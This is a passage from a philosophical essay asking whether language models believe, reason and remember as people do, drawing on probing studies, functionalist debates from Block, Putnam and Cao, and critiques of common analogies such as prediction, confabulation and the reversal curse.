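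A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on other sentences of that kind. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they labelled nearly all true negated sentences as false and nearly all false ones as true. By the middle layers, they handled both kinds well. The early layers seem to represent a sentence's wording, while what it claims is represented only later. This can't fully explain the failure on LLaMA 30b, because those probes read layers near the end of the model. The model's age or the choice of training sentences may have caused that failure.

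Poulis and colleagues also found limits to uniformity. Truth became readable in early layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for sums and for claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Probes also generalized less well to problems with more steps. Herrmann and Levinstein had allowed for something like this, since the whole procedure could still count as one method if researchers had a theory of which layer to read for which sentence.

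The newest evidence concerns whether models use the information they represent. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' own answers in six models before and after post-training. In every model, probes detected almost perfectly whether statements were true, both with and without "not". Before post-training, several models' answers about the same statements didn't reflect this information, and post-training corrected those answers.

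On a different question, post-training made the models' answers worse on average. Laubrock asked them whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers did not. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged chat messages that included their own. Whatever the wording of the question, GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7 per cent of its own messages as AI-written and Claude at most 14 per cent.

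Under Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, a model does not fully believe something it represents but can't use. But a model has had little practice answering questions before post-training, so if it fails to use the information in its answers, the test could be hiding an ability. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the model uses the same information in a task it does well, such as continuing a story in which the fact matters.

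For simple facts, the more capable post-trained models come fairly close to meeting the four conditions, although no study has tested one model on all of them. The case that models have beliefs is much weaker for claims that take several steps to check.

### Attitudes that need not match ours

Some philosophers accept that models represent facts but doubt that they have beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's answers may change too much with the wording of the prompt for it to have stable beliefs like a person's. Philosophers call belief and desire propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as that it will rain. David Chalmers suggested a way around the dispute in 2025. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, he wants researchers to look for "generalized propositional attitudes", which leave out features specific to human belief and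 desire.

Suppose a model treats it as true throughout one conversation that a user's train leaves at six. It plans her afternoon around that time and objects when she suggests leaving home at ten past six. In a new conversation the next day, the model retains none of this. A person who believed something so firmly would normally still believe it the next morning. On Chalmers's approach, researchers could study the model's state during the conversation, and how the model uses it, without first deciding whether that state counts as a belief.

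The category risks becoming too broad. If a generalized belief is any state that carries information and affects behaviour, then a thermostat has one about the temperature of the room. Conditions like Herrmann and Levinstein's can help exclude such cases. A thermostat's state is accurate and has a use, but the thermostat can't combine "the room is cold" with any other claim, so the state has almost none of the coherence they require.

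### Language models as scientific models of people

A model can also be useful for studying people without having their capacities. In science, a model is something researchers study to learn about something else, and the two can differ a great deal. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt give the example of Newton's account of Mercury, which treats the planet as a point, gets the orbit slightly wrong and doesn't explain how gravity crosses space, yet is an excellent model for many purposes. Models can leave things out, and they can represent a pattern without representing the mechanism behind it.

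Ladyman and Nefdt argue that whether a language model is a good model depends on what it is supposed to be a model of. They consider language models good models of the text they trained on, since they predict it well, but only decent models of how people learn language, because no child learns from trillions of written words. They are cautiously optimistic about language models as models of language itself. They think language models capture some of its "modal structure", meaning what can and can't happen in a language as well as what does. In one early experiment, a network correctly chose a singular or plural verb 99 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent of the time with up to four distracting nouns between it and its subject. Ladyman and Nefdt place language models somewhere between Ptolemy, who predicted the planets' positions with the earth at the centre, and Kepler, who had the orbits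 right but not the forces.

Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, also separates language from the mind. He treats a language such as English as public and social, and argues that language models are models of this public language. If he is right, we can learn a lot about English from a model but very little about what happens in an English speaker's head.

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish showing how something could happen from showing how it does happen. Their example of the former is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when a counter needed only a third of its neighbours to match, the counters ended up in separate blocks. The model doesn't explain why any actual city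 is segregated, but it refutes the claim that segregation requires strong prejudice. Similarly, a language model that learns a grammatical rule is evidence against the old claim that nobody could learn the rule from text alone.

The strength of the evidence that language models resemble humans depends on which grammatical rule is tested. Suzuki and Sugawara cite one study in which many models did poorly on several complex constructions and often learned patterns found in no human language more easily than natural ones. Another study found that models generally respected the hierarchical structure of sentences.

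A model has to meet stricter requirements to show how people actually process language. Suzuki and Sugawara take these requirements from Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins. The model must receive the same kind of input as people and predict a broad range of their behaviour. Its internal states must also correspond to those of a brain, roughly as one person's brain corresponds to another's. Some object-recognition networks arguably meet these requirements. They take in images and make mistakes similar to those of people and other primates, and their lower, middle and higher layers match successive stages of the brain's visual system.

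Suzuki and Sugawara think language models don't yet qualify. The models underestimate how long people take to read garden-path sentences, and they train on far more text than a child hears. Participants in the BabyLM Challenge competition have trained models on at most 100 million words, about what a child might hear by the age of 13. Some of these models did about as well on grammar as models trained on trillions of words. But many of the best went through the text hundreds or thousands of times, and a model that makes 500 passes through 100 million words processes 50 billion words in total.

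The evidence from brains is also disputed. Language models predict much of the brain activity of people reading sentences, but untrained models predict some of it too. A later analysis traced much of the match to simple factors such as sentence length. Neuroscientists don't agree on where the classic language areas begin and end, so it is unclear what a language model's layers should match.

Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that linguists who dismiss language models and those who want to replace linguistic theory with them both make the mistake of treating explanation as all or nothing. A language model can be strong evidence about what can be learned even if it is poor evidence about how people read.

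### Whether this view avoids the question

Someone who asked whether models think like people may find it evasive to be given a list of capacities, each with its own conditions. She may also suspect that the list will never end, because if a model doesn't quite believe, a philosopher can always say that it has a generalized belief, or a belief that falls short on uniformity. No result would then count against the claim that the model has some form of belief.

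Millière and Rathkopf accept that we have to start from human capacities, because those are the ones we know. They borrow the idea of an "investigative kind" from the philosopher Ali Boyle. On this approach, researchers use human belief to decide what to look for first, but a model's state can count as cognitive without matching human belief in every respect. Millière and Rathkopf expect the categories to change as researchers learn more, and some later categories may have no human counterpart.

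This reply needs a limit on new terms. A new psychological term for models should help someone predict or change what a model does, just as doctors divided diabetes into types because patients with different types need different treatment. A "hidden ability" that never shows up under any conditions would not meet this requirement. Laubrock's distinction between what a model represents and what it reads out does, because it implies that further training could correct a model's answers without teaching it new facts. Post-training did roughly that for the negated statements.

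Cappelen and Dever infer that ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and goals from the fact that it answers questions. They would object to judging capacities separately because they think the capacities occur together. Some definitions of reasoning also require beliefs, so a verdict on one can settle the other. But Laubrock's results show that a model can represent the truth well and still answer badly, so each capacity has to be checked separately.

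The charge of evasion is fairest where the conditions can be met to different degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how coherent a state must be to count as a belief, so two people could agree about every experimental result and still disagree about whether a model has beliefs. If they also agree about what the model will do next, they have little left to argue about except how similar a state must be to a human belief to be called one.

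## How much two systems must share to have the same capacity

To decide how closely a state must resemble a human belief to count as a belief, we need an account of what makes any state a belief. The dominant account is functionalism, which Block, in *What is Functionalism?*, describes as the view that a mental state's causes and effects make it the state it is. Pain, for instance, results from injury and leads to worry, crying out and attempts to get relief. For a functionalist, any state with those causes and effects is pain, whatever it is physically made of.

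### What functionalists require

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) illustrates the idea with a drinks machine. A Coke costs ten cents, and the machine accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). This table describes all its behaviour:

| Coin inserted | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Give nothing, go to state 2 | Give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| Dime | Give a Coke, stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

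In the table for a drinks machine, state 2 means that the machine has already received a nickel. The table doesn't specify what the state physically is, so it could be a lever's position or a charge in a chip. Nobody thinks a drinks machine has desires, but functionalists think that something like a much larger table could describe a mind, and that anything with the same organization would have the same kinds of mental state.

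In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a state in a table of this kind, with probabilities in place of fixed instructions. He was arguing against the view that pain is a physical state of the brain. On that view, mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all share some physical state when in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in it. The view also covered every other mental state, so it would be refuted if even one, such as hunger, were physically different in an octopus and a person. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that such an exception existed.

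This is the classic argument for multiple realizability. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that the argument doesn't imply a mind could be made of just any material. Similarly, a knife can be made of steel or ceramic but not butter.

Putnam also gives functional similarity arguments some direct support by calling it a truism that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organization, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. He was thinking of animals, and the truism is less reliable for a system that learned its behaviour from human text. He admits that everything has some functional organization under some description, so a functionalist must still say which organization a given capacity requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Putnam later turned against functionalism, arguing that two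 creatures could share a mental state without being in the same computational state.

### Too loose or too strict

Block doubted that anyone could specify the right organization. He thought every version of functionalism is either "liberal", meaning it attributes minds to things that lack them, or "chauvinist", meaning it denies minds to things that have them.

If a theory requires only that a system have some inputs and outputs, related in the right way, the economy of Bolivia could meet the requirement. A rich man could manipulate it until its credits and debits were related to one another as his own perceptions, thoughts and actions are. Block considered it certain that the economy would still have no mental states. A theory can exclude Bolivia's economy by requiring light on eyes as input and limb movements as output, but it then also excludes intelligent creatures shaped like snakes,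 and even a badly burned person who could communicate only by changing her brain's electrical activity in Morse code.

The same difficulty arises for language models. No text-only model can qualify if human inputs are described as sights and sounds, but models qualify easily if the inputs are described as questions and the outputs as answers. However, functionalists want to define the mind in non-mental terms, and "question" and "answer" arguably already imply a mind.

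A theory also has to describe what happens between input and output. It could do this using the roles that common sense gives to mental states. For example, people who believe it is raining and want to stay dry tend to take umbrellas. Block imagines a human-looking robot whose head contains a crowd of little men, each of whom follows the instructions in one square of an enormous table that describes a real person. The robot would fit the common-sense description, but Block finds it bizarre to suppose that it feels anything. He acknowledges that this is mainly a problem for functionalist theories of feeling, and less so for functionalist theories of thought.

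For thought, the bigger danger is chauvinism. Block describes Martians who learn from our textbooks and enjoy our films but give different results in subtle psychological experiments. A theory that defines thought by the roles scientific psychology discovers in people would imply that these Martians have no thoughts, which Block calls crude human chauvinism. By the same standard, GPT-5's ease with centre-embedded sentences, which people find hard, would count against its understanding any sentence at all.

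Block saw one possible solution, a "universal psychology" that covers every creature with a mind. It might need a family of belief-like concepts in place of our single concept of belief, an idea similar to the generalized attitudes Chalmers proposed decades later. In 1978 Block thought nobody could know whether such a science was possible. Language models now provide cases on which to test it. But Block also held that differences in a system's internal processing are grounds for doubting that it has a mind, if our only reason for thinking it has one is that somebody built it to be functionally equivalent to us.

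The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different dilemma, from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal is irrelevant and they do not count as two different realizations of a corkscrew. Two devices that work in different ways may have little in common except a trivial truth such as "mousetraps catch mice", and Shapiro doubts that grouping them together is scientifically useful. Temperature suggests a reply. In a gas, it is the average energy of the molecules' motion, but even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature, and the laws of temperature are not trivial. To answer Shapiro, someone who says that both people and models reason should be able to name something that follows from this besides the fact that both solve the puzzles.

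### How finely to describe them

Putnam's octopus seems to share hunger with us but not a brain state. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argue that this impression comes from describing hunger coarsely and brains in fine detail. Hunger is the same in both animals if it is described only as a state that leads to looking for food, but a more detailed description would separate them, since an octopus and a person look for different foods in different ways. Whether brains look alike also depends on the description. In the early twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann compared the brains of 55 species and gave the same numbers to areas he thought corresponded. Bechtel and Mundale think most apparent cases of one mental state with many physical bases disappear when the mental states and the brains are described at the same level of detail.

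Suppose a second drinks machine tracks the total money it has kept since it was installed, and has a different internal state for every possible total, whereas the first machine has only two states. The second machine gives nothing for a nickel when its total is a multiple of ten cents, and gives a Coke for a nickel at any other total. If we treat all the multiples of ten as state 1 and all the other totals as state 2, both machines fit the same table, so whether they have the same organization depends on whether we group the totals.

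Levels of detail are harder to match between minds and brains than this example suggests. The blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* points out that vision, colour vision and three-colour vision are increasingly fine psychological categories, and raises the question of what the corresponding series would be in biology. A finer description also doesn't always reveal more differences. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different nervous systems, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the same chain of molecules helps turn short-term memories into lasting ones in all three, so their memories are more alike at the level of molecules than of brain regions.

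Bechtel and Mundale also argue from the success of neuroscience. Researchers learn about human vision by studying monkeys, which would be surprising if the same capacity had a different basis in each species. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that the physical details of one system can be informative even if other systems could do the same thing differently. People can play chess with coconuts instead of carved pieces, but someone working out the rules by watching a game with carved pieces would still learn something from seeing that the eight pieces in the front row are identical.

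Bechtel and Mundale limit their claim to living things, and a person and a language model differ physically far more than a person and a monkey do. Their argument does provide a rule for comparisons, though. If "reasoning" means only getting from a problem to its solution when applied to a model, it has to mean the same when applied to people. By that definition, people and models both reason, but so does any program that solves the problem by brute force.

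Even a detailed functional description usually leaves out the parts that carry out the functions. A textbook may explain how someone remembers a telephone number by saying that she stores it, keeps it active and retrieves it. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver call such descriptions incomplete sketches of mechanisms, which would become full explanations if the missing parts were filled in. They argue that psychology and neuroscience describe aspects of the same mechanisms. If they are right, anyone who says that a model stores and retrieves a fact is committed to the model having parts that do so, and examining the model could show that it has none.

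Some philosophers think a functional description can explain a capacity without a description of the mechanism behind it. Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, argues that a psychological explanation can be a good one even when nobody knows anything about the neurons. Sternberg's memory experiment supports this view, because the hypothesis that people search the whole list explained their answer times without any account of brain cells. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, sides with Piccinini and Craver against several of their critics, but argues that functional analysis also describes the structure of a task and may be a distinct kind of explanation if tasks do not depend on mechanisms. Long multiplication does seem to have steps that anyone can state without mentioning brains or chips. But this doesn't show that a particular person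 or model follows those steps, so it gives little help to someone inferring a capacity from correct answers.

### Whether the material matters

A functionalist can say that silicon is as good as brain tissue provided that it plays the same role. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, accepts the condition but doubts that anything except brain tissue could meet it. Her argument is itself functionalist:

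1. A mental state depends on the roles that the parts of the system play.
2. The parts of a brain do much more than send one another electrical pulses.
3. The more jobs a part has to do at once, the fewer materials can do them all.
4. So the brain's full organization probably can't exist in a very different material.

Step 2 relies on decades of neuroscience. Neurons also communicate through nitric oxide, a gas that spreads to cells they aren't directly connected to. Cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them, so a brain's energy supply and its information processing are not separate systems.

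Philosophers have often imagined replacing a brain's cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Pylyshyn thought the person would very probably go on talking as before. But a chip that did everything a neuron does would have to release and respond to the same chemicals, at the right speed, and change with experience as a neuron does. A computer could simulate the chemistry instead, but Cao notes that simulating even two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

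Engineers use extra energy to keep an ordinary computer's calculations separate from the material that runs them. For example, *The case against medium independence* (2024) points out that a computer needs fans to stop its own heat from interfering with its calculations. This separation always takes energy, so the most energy-efficient design never has it. Evolution had to save energy, so it plausibly produced brains in which computation and material are mixed. But this doesn't show that a machine with more energy available couldn't do the same computation while keeping the two separate.

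People sometimes object that problem solving must be possible in any material, because an answer is the same whether a person speaks it or a screen displays it. Cao replies that this confuses the output with the process. A chess program can output its move in any form because we can translate them all, but this is no evidence that it finds the move in a way that resembles ours.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and the neuroscientist Anil Seth also think that biology may matter to the mind, but their claims mainly concern consciousness. Cao says that hers does not. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, similarly distinguishes Cao's view from Block's more recent one. Block holds that biology contributes something, at least to consciousness, beyond any function. Cao thinks biology matters because it performs functions that nothing else can. A person could therefore accept that no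 computer will be conscious and still think that some computers reason.

Functionalists usually reply that a difference in material doesn't by itself show a difference in capacity. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies this reply to AI, arguing that finding out whether an artificial network thinks requires examining its reasoning capacities, not just pointing out that it runs on silicon. Cao could agree, since she objects to silicon only because of what it can't do. The more effective reply is that the role of a neuron is much more detailed than the role of an inference. Nitric oxide may well affect how quickly someone spots a contradiction, but showing that nothing can spot a contradiction without it would take a further argument.

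Cao largely grants this. Her doubts apply to the whole collection of states that make up a mind in everyday life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's functions matter to them. She also acknowledges that a very fine-grained functionalism leads towards biological chauvinism. Her argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that a language model has a mind just like ours than against the claim that it can do logic, where it is weak.

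At the other extreme, Pelczar argues that what lies between a brain's inputs and outputs makes no difference to cognition. He imagines replacing a person's brain with a lookup machine like Block's, built from spreadsheets, while her body behaves exactly as before. Most functionalists would say that she no longer had a mind, but Pelczar holds that she would still believe that voles are mammals. His view avoids chauvinism about internal wiring, but anyone who agrees with Block about lookup machines will regard it as a clear case of liberalism.

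### Four definitions of reasoning

Philosophers' definitions of reasoning run from strict to permissive in much the same way. Millière and Buckner survey four of them, and a simple inference shows how they differ:

- If it is Monday, the museum is closed.
- It is Monday.
- So the museum is closed.

Paul Boghossian's definition, the strictest, requires the thinker to take the premises to justify the conclusion. A woman who thinks "Monday" and then "museum closed" only because an advertising jingle linked the two has not reasoned, even if she is right. To reason in this sense, a model would need beliefs, or something close to them, and would have to treat some as support for others. One test would be to tell it that the museum changed its hours last year and see whether it gives up the conclusion for that reason while still believing that it is Monday. Researchers would also want to find an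 internal state that represents the support and show that changing it changes whether the model draws the conclusion.

A reasoning trace containing "since it is Monday, the museum must be closed" is only weak evidence that the model reached its answer for that reason. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which models did better after training on traces that were invalid or even nonsensical, so the words in a trace need not be the reasons for the answer. Boghossian's requirement that a thinker take the premises to support the conclusion also faces a well-known regress. If taking them to support it is a further belief, the thinker may need yet another belief to get from all of these to the conclusion, and so on without end. Other critics say that the requirement excludes animals and the unconscious reasoning that people do all the time.

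Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum do not require the thinker to recognize that the premises support the conclusion. For what they call a bare inferential transition, the premises must have parts, as sentences do, and the system must move from premises to conclusion by a truth-preserving logical rule. A model would need a reusable representation of "it is Monday" that appears both as the second premise and inside the first, a conditional about a museum. If researchers changed it to "it is Tuesday" in the second premise only, the model should no longer draw the conclusion. It should also handle "If it is glorp, the fendle is brim" as easily as the premise about the museum. Good results with invented words would be evidence for a general rule, but not for sentence-like parts, since a network might follow the rule with another kind of representation. Millière and Buckner regard it as an open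 question whether any transformer fully meets this definition.

Nicholas Shea distinguishes two kinds of computation, and this distinction can serve as a looser definition. Some computations depend on content, as when a model has learned to follow "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", while others apply the same procedure whatever the content. A model relies on content if it outputs that a museum is closed because its training text described many museums that close on Mondays. Researchers can test which kind of computation a model uses by keeping the form of a problem and changing its subject, especially to one where the valid conclusion sounds false. They can then look inside the model for a procedure that stays the same. They have found circuits that work independently of content, though information the model has learned about the world can override them.

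It would be unfair to require that content never interfere with reasoning. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and we don't say they are incapable of reasoning. But independence from content isn't enough for reasoning either. A pocket calculator satisfies Shea's condition perfectly, since it adds apples and aeroplanes in exactly the same way, yet it doesn't reason.

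Buckner's own definition is the most permissive of the four, designed to include animals without language. It allows representations that are more like maps than sentences, and it counts useful rules of thumb as rules. A crow that picks up an unfamiliar piece of wire because it resembles sticks that worked before could qualify. To qualify, a language model would need procedures that respond to the structure of a situation and carry over to new ones, rather than stored pairs of questions and answers. The relevant evidence is its performance on altered versions of familiar problems. If a model's answer to whether a kilogram of metal or two kilograms of feathers is heavier is that they weigh the same, it has probably reproduced the answer to the well-known trick question. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems could still fail on such variations.

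A model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture almost certainly reasons in Buckner's sense, because it is very hard to see how it could have done so without procedures that carry over to new problems. Lean's check shows that every step of the formal version is valid, but not that the model took each step because it recognized the support for it, as Boghossian would require. Millière and Buckner likewise consider the case for reasoning tenuous on the most demanding definitions and increasingly good on the functional ones.

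### Whether the purpose can decide

Bechtel and Mundale say that the right level of detail depends on why someone is making the comparison. A wine waiter can ignore whether a corkscrew is steel or aluminium, but someone sorting metal for recycling can't. Similarly, how much an AI system must share with people to count as reasoning might depend on why someone is asking whether it reasons.

A thin description is often the best one for prediction. Pylyshyn gives the example of an American who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit. Someone who knew only which of his neurons and muscles had been active would find it much harder, because there are countless physical ways to learn a number, notice a crash and press a button. Similarly, a user who thinks of a chatbot as reasoning about her train times may predict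 its answers well without knowing how it works. Such predictions become risky in situations unlike those where they have succeeded.

Explanation needs more detail. According to a standard that Suzuki and Sugawara describe, an explanatory model must include some of the mechanism as well as the inputs and outputs. Cao and Yamins add that it may leave out details if it keeps the features that produce the behaviour. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) likewise notes that an explanation need not go down to the level of atoms. So a psychologist who uses a model to explain why people accept believable but invalid arguments has to show that the model makes the mistake for similar reasons, but not that it contains the chemicals found in the brain, such as nitric oxide.

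Trust is harder to place on this scale. Suppose a hospital wants a model to check prescriptions and finds that it is right about 10,000 routine ones. That may be enough to trust it with other routine prescriptions. Before relying on it for a patient with a rare combination of illnesses, the hospital needs to know whether the model's procedure depends on something that only routine cases have in common. The procedure needn't resemble a pharmacist's. But if doctors want to correct the model by giving it reasons, they need it to drop a conclusion when they refute a premise, which restores much of Boghossian's requirement.

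A purpose can therefore narrow the choice, but only for people who share it. Boghossian, who is trying to say what inference is, could reasonably answer that a hospital's needs have no bearing on that. People can also choose a purpose to suit the verdict they want, or change it halfway through an argument. McGrath and Russin accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of a similar switch. They say the two used a loose sense of "implementation" to say that neural networks might merely implement the symbolic rules of classical theories, then a strict sense to conclude that networks had nothing to teach psychologists. Defenders of language models can make the opposite mistake. A company that shows its model reasons in Buckner's sense has not shown that the model will revise its conclusion when a doctor points out an error.

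## What common comparisons between AI and people leave out

In everyday arguments, people rarely say which definition of a capacity they have in mind. They say that people and chatbots both predict, make things up, remember, and learn by reading. Each of these statements is true in some sense, but none of them supports a conclusion that depends on something the verb leaves out.

Robert Long (2026), in *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, describes a quarrel between a sneering critic of language models and a defender. The critic says that the models only predict the next token, make things up, contradict themselves and can't reliably report their own states. The defender answers that humans do all of this too. Long admits that he may have invented both characters, but each has real counterparts. Vannacci thought token prediction made it unnecessary to credit models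 with intelligence. When models advised walking to the car wash, Sripada suggested that people might make the same mistake.

The critic treats any difference as decisive, while the defender treats a shared label as proof that no difference is worth discussing. Long agrees with the defender that confused and fallible beings can still be intelligent. But he thinks a particular pattern of errors can be good evidence about a system if someone explains what the pattern implies. This is close to Bartha's test for analogies, which is whether a known difference breaks the connection the argument relies on.

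In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against researchers' habit of giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, after abilities they hoped the programs would have. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested that a researcher rename the UNDERSTAND routine G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. The same test can be applied to "memory", "learning" and "hallucination", which are now standard technical terms. Replacing the word with a description of what the system does shows how much of the argument depended on the word, though it doesn't show that the system lacks the ability.

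### Both predict

People and language models both use earlier words to anticipate the next one. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they also register surprise when the word arrives and represent each word in its context.

People who make this comparison often have in mind predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. On these theories, people predict far more than words. A woman reaching for a cup predicts how her arm will feel as it moves and how heavy the cup will be. Her brain also predicts bodily states such as her temperature. Long points out that even if all human thought were prediction, people would not be next-token predictors.

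Predictions about the body also have a different purpose. When a model predicts the wrong token in pretraining, the algorithm adjusts the model to fit the text. If a woman's temperature falls to 35 degrees, she shivers or puts on a coat, which brings it back to the 37 degrees her brain expects. It would be dangerous for her brain to start expecting 35 instead. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) argues that an organism has to control signals from inside its body to survive, so they are not just another kind of input. Training a model on pictures as well as text would not remove this difference.

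Language models and people both predict upcoming words, but newer models' predictions have become less like people's. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews studies that compare models' predictions with the time people spend reading each word. In early studies, models that were better at predicting text also matched reading times better. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, because the newest models predict words that ordinary readers can't. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model puts most of its probability on "Tupelo", but many readers don't know where Elvis was born and probably just expect the name of some city. One study found the best match with reading times in models trained on about two billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models receive.

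These differences don't matter if the defender claims only that a system can both predict and think. A critic who says that models "just" predict still commits the redescription fallacy, whatever the models predict. The differences do matter if she concludes that prediction gives models whatever it gives people. That conclusion is plausible for grammar, which a system may be able to learn from words alone, but much less plausible for hunger, which on these theories involves predictions about a body that has to be fed.

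### Both make things up

When a language model invents a scientific reference, people usually say that it hallucinates. Some researchers prefer "confabulates", the psychologists' word for giving a false account without meaning to deceive. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes two forms of confabulation in people. Patients with certain brain injuries give plausible but false explanations of their own behaviour and believe them. Healthy people do something milder. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

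*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) makes an unusually strong claim of likeness. It compares model hallucination with confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking, and calls the parallel "formal" rather than metaphorical. It matches the two item by item: both fill gaps, both sound confident, and both need somebody else to check the facts. But the items it lists as root causes are damage to the brain in one case and the design of the network in the other. The patient's memory worked before the damage, while the model is working as its developers built it. The descriptions match because they are thin, and more detailed ones differ:

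| | Patient with memory loss | Healthy person explaining a choice | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical trigger | A question about her own past | "Why did you pick that one?" | A question about a fact it never learned well or can't retrieve |
| Typical pattern | False memories that she believes | A sensible reason that played no part in the choice | Fluent text with invented names, dates or references |
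| Likely cause | Brain damage | Little access to what produced the choice | Gaps in training, failed retrieval, and rewards for guessing |

Someone bluffing in an exam may be a better match for the model. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) collected people's responses to questions they couldn't answer. One person, writing about an American retirement account, used the correct financial vocabulary but invented a flat 15 per cent tax on withdrawals and a rule that withdrawals must start at 65. Models produce very similar inventions. But a bluffer presumably knows she is bluffing, unlike the patients and the shoppers, and the text of a wrong answer doesn't show whether a model has any comparable signal that it is making something up.

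The causes of model fabrication also vary. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" only for errors that no change at the time of asking can fix, because the fact was missing from the training text or the model never learned it properly. In a "semantic illusion", the model has learned the fact but fails to use it, much as people who know the story of Noah miss the error when someone asks about Moses and the Ark.

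The second kind of error seems to be common. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95 to 98 per cent of the facts when given the passage leading up to each one. But for a quarter to a third of them, the models failed at least one of four questions when answering without a reasoning trace. With a trace, reasoning models recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of those they hadn't stored. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a further cause in 2025: most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train models to score well also train them to guess.

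Defenders of the comparison between AI fabrication and human confabulation are right that fabrication doesn't show that a model knows nothing, since people who confabulate still know many things. But a model's statements don't necessarily deserve the same trust as a colleague's. A lawyer may misremember what a court decided, but she is unlikely to remember an entire judgment that never existed, with quotations and a case number. ChatGPT invented such judgments for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who filed them with a New York court in 2023. The lawyers would have been safer with a comparison that included the kind of mistake to expect.

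### Both remember

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) separates three things that people call a chatbot's memory. The weights contain a compressed, imperfect record of the training text, and they don't change while people use the model. The context window holds the current conversation, which affects the answers only as long as it stays there. The product may also keep notes in an ordinary database and copy some of them into later prompts. So if a chatbot asks about a user's sick dog a week after the user mentioned it, a note about the dog was probably copied into the prompt.

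A model's weights, context window and stored notes roughly correspond to a person's general knowledge, working memory and diary, but they work differently. People soon forget the exact wording of what they read. Oh and Linzen report that when a passage appears twice, models predict its words with near certainty the second time, while people don't. A person can, however, form a lasting memory of a single conversation without being retrained. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that such memories of particular events let people return to an experience and draw conclusions they had no use for at the time, and that learning in the weights does this badly.

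One example is the reversal curse, in which training a language model on a fact in one direction doesn't make the fact available in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in many wordings but always in the same order. Given the description, the model supplied the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. Given the name, it supplied the right description 0.1 per cent of the time. In a second set of facts, where the name came first in training, the model given the description assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. But when "A is B" was in the prompt, models such as GPT-4 easily inferred that B is A.

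GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. Berglund and colleagues found that it could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the child only 33 per cent of the time when given those parents' names. It correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data.

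People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet, but they readily form reverse links, even when those links don't help them. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, taught 60 people by trial and error which picture to choose after seeing another. Suppose B was the right choice after A, but after B the right choice was C and the wrong one was A. Anyone who had formed a link from B back to A would be tempted to choose A. People did worse on trials with this temptation than on those without it. Pigeons in an earlier study with the same kind of task showed no such difference.

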